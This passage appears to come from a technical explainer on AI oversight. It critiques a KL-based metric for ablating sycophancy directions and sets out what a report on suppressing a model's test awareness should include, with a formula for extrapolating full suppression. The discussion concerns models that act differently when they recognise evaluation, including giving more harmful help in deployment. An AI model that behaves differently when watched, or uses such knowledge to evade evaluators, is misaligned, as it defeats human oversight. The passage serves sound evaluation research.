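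necessity = (K_directions − K_random) / (K_layer − K_random)

Each K is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. The three interventions are removing the chosen directions, removing random directions, and setting the layer's whole activation to zero.

Zeroing an activation can destroy much more than sycophancy. Suppose zeroing gives a K of 5, removing random directions gives 0, and removing every trace of sycophancy would give 0.05. Perfect removal would score only 0.01 (0.05/5), so an intervention could score this low even if it removed most of the sycophantic effect on the next token. A fairer test would measure how far the ablated model's answers move back toward those it gives under the neutral prompt.

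Jain and colleagues also removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token. The instruction to be agreeable remained at earlier positions, where later attention heads could read it again. The redundancy may therefore be in the text, as with recovery from corrupted inputs. Removing the directions at all positions and in later layers would test this explanation.

Their other evidence for redundancy is ambiguous. At layer 18, a probe trained on what was left outside the chosen directions had a recall of only 0.29 to 0.41, which suggests that those directions held much of the layer's readable information. The researchers also call two attention heads redundant when removing both does little more damage than removing one. This is how an AND gate behaves, where both heads are needed, whereas heads that back each other up would behave like an OR gate.

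So the study doesn't establish whether the sycophancy that survived came from a backup, from the prompt or from a measure that understates successful removal. The experiments cover one model, and sycophancy that arises without a prompted persona might respond differently.

### What to report with a suppression result

A finding that "suppressing test awareness changed little" can be reassuring or nearly meaningless, depending on what else the overseer measured. A useful report would include:

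- Behaviour rates with error ranges for the unsteered model, each vector and each control, along with the number of prompts. A description such as "modest" doesn't let readers judge the risk.
- The number of random vectors and the spread of their effects. If four test vectors and four random ones were equally irrelevant, one of the test vectors would still have the largest effect half of the time. With 76 random vectors, this would happen 5% of the time.
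- Awareness before and after suppression, both spoken and unspoken, and the detector's rate of false alarms on real use. The detector should not depend on the same direction as the steering vector.
- The kinds of awareness that remain, including what the model takes the test to measure.
- Results at several strengths and layers, with coherence and general ability at each. A result at a single strength can't show whether a stronger intervention would have revealed more.
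- A trial on a version of the same model with a known, deliberately trained difference between tests and deployment, preferably one that depends on several cues.
- A comparison with real use, such as the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and the effect of the same vector on requests from real users.
- A search for components that take over under suppression, using the procedure for detecting backups. If nobody has searched, the report should leave the cause of any remaining awareness open.

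The overseer can then give a rough estimate of what complete suppression would have done. If suppression removes a fraction s of the model's test recognition and changes a behaviour by Δ percentage points,

full change ≈ Δ / s

In the first example, recognition fell from 80% to 40%, so s is 0.5, and harmful help rose by 3.6 points. Dividing 3.6 by 0.5 gives an estimated full change of 7.2 points, which yields the correct deployment rate of 10%. The estimate assumes that the remaining awareness has the same effect as the awareness removed, and that the vector only reduces awareness. The first assumption can fail when there are different kinds of awareness, and the second fails if the vector also weakens the model's suspicion of misuse.

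The same formula limits how much an overseer can be reassured by seeing no change in behaviour. Suppose the measurement could have missed an increase of 1 point. If the suppression removed only a quarter of the model's test recognition, the increase in deployment could be as large as 4 points. If the overseer doesn't know how much recognition was left, the result puts no upper limit on that increase.
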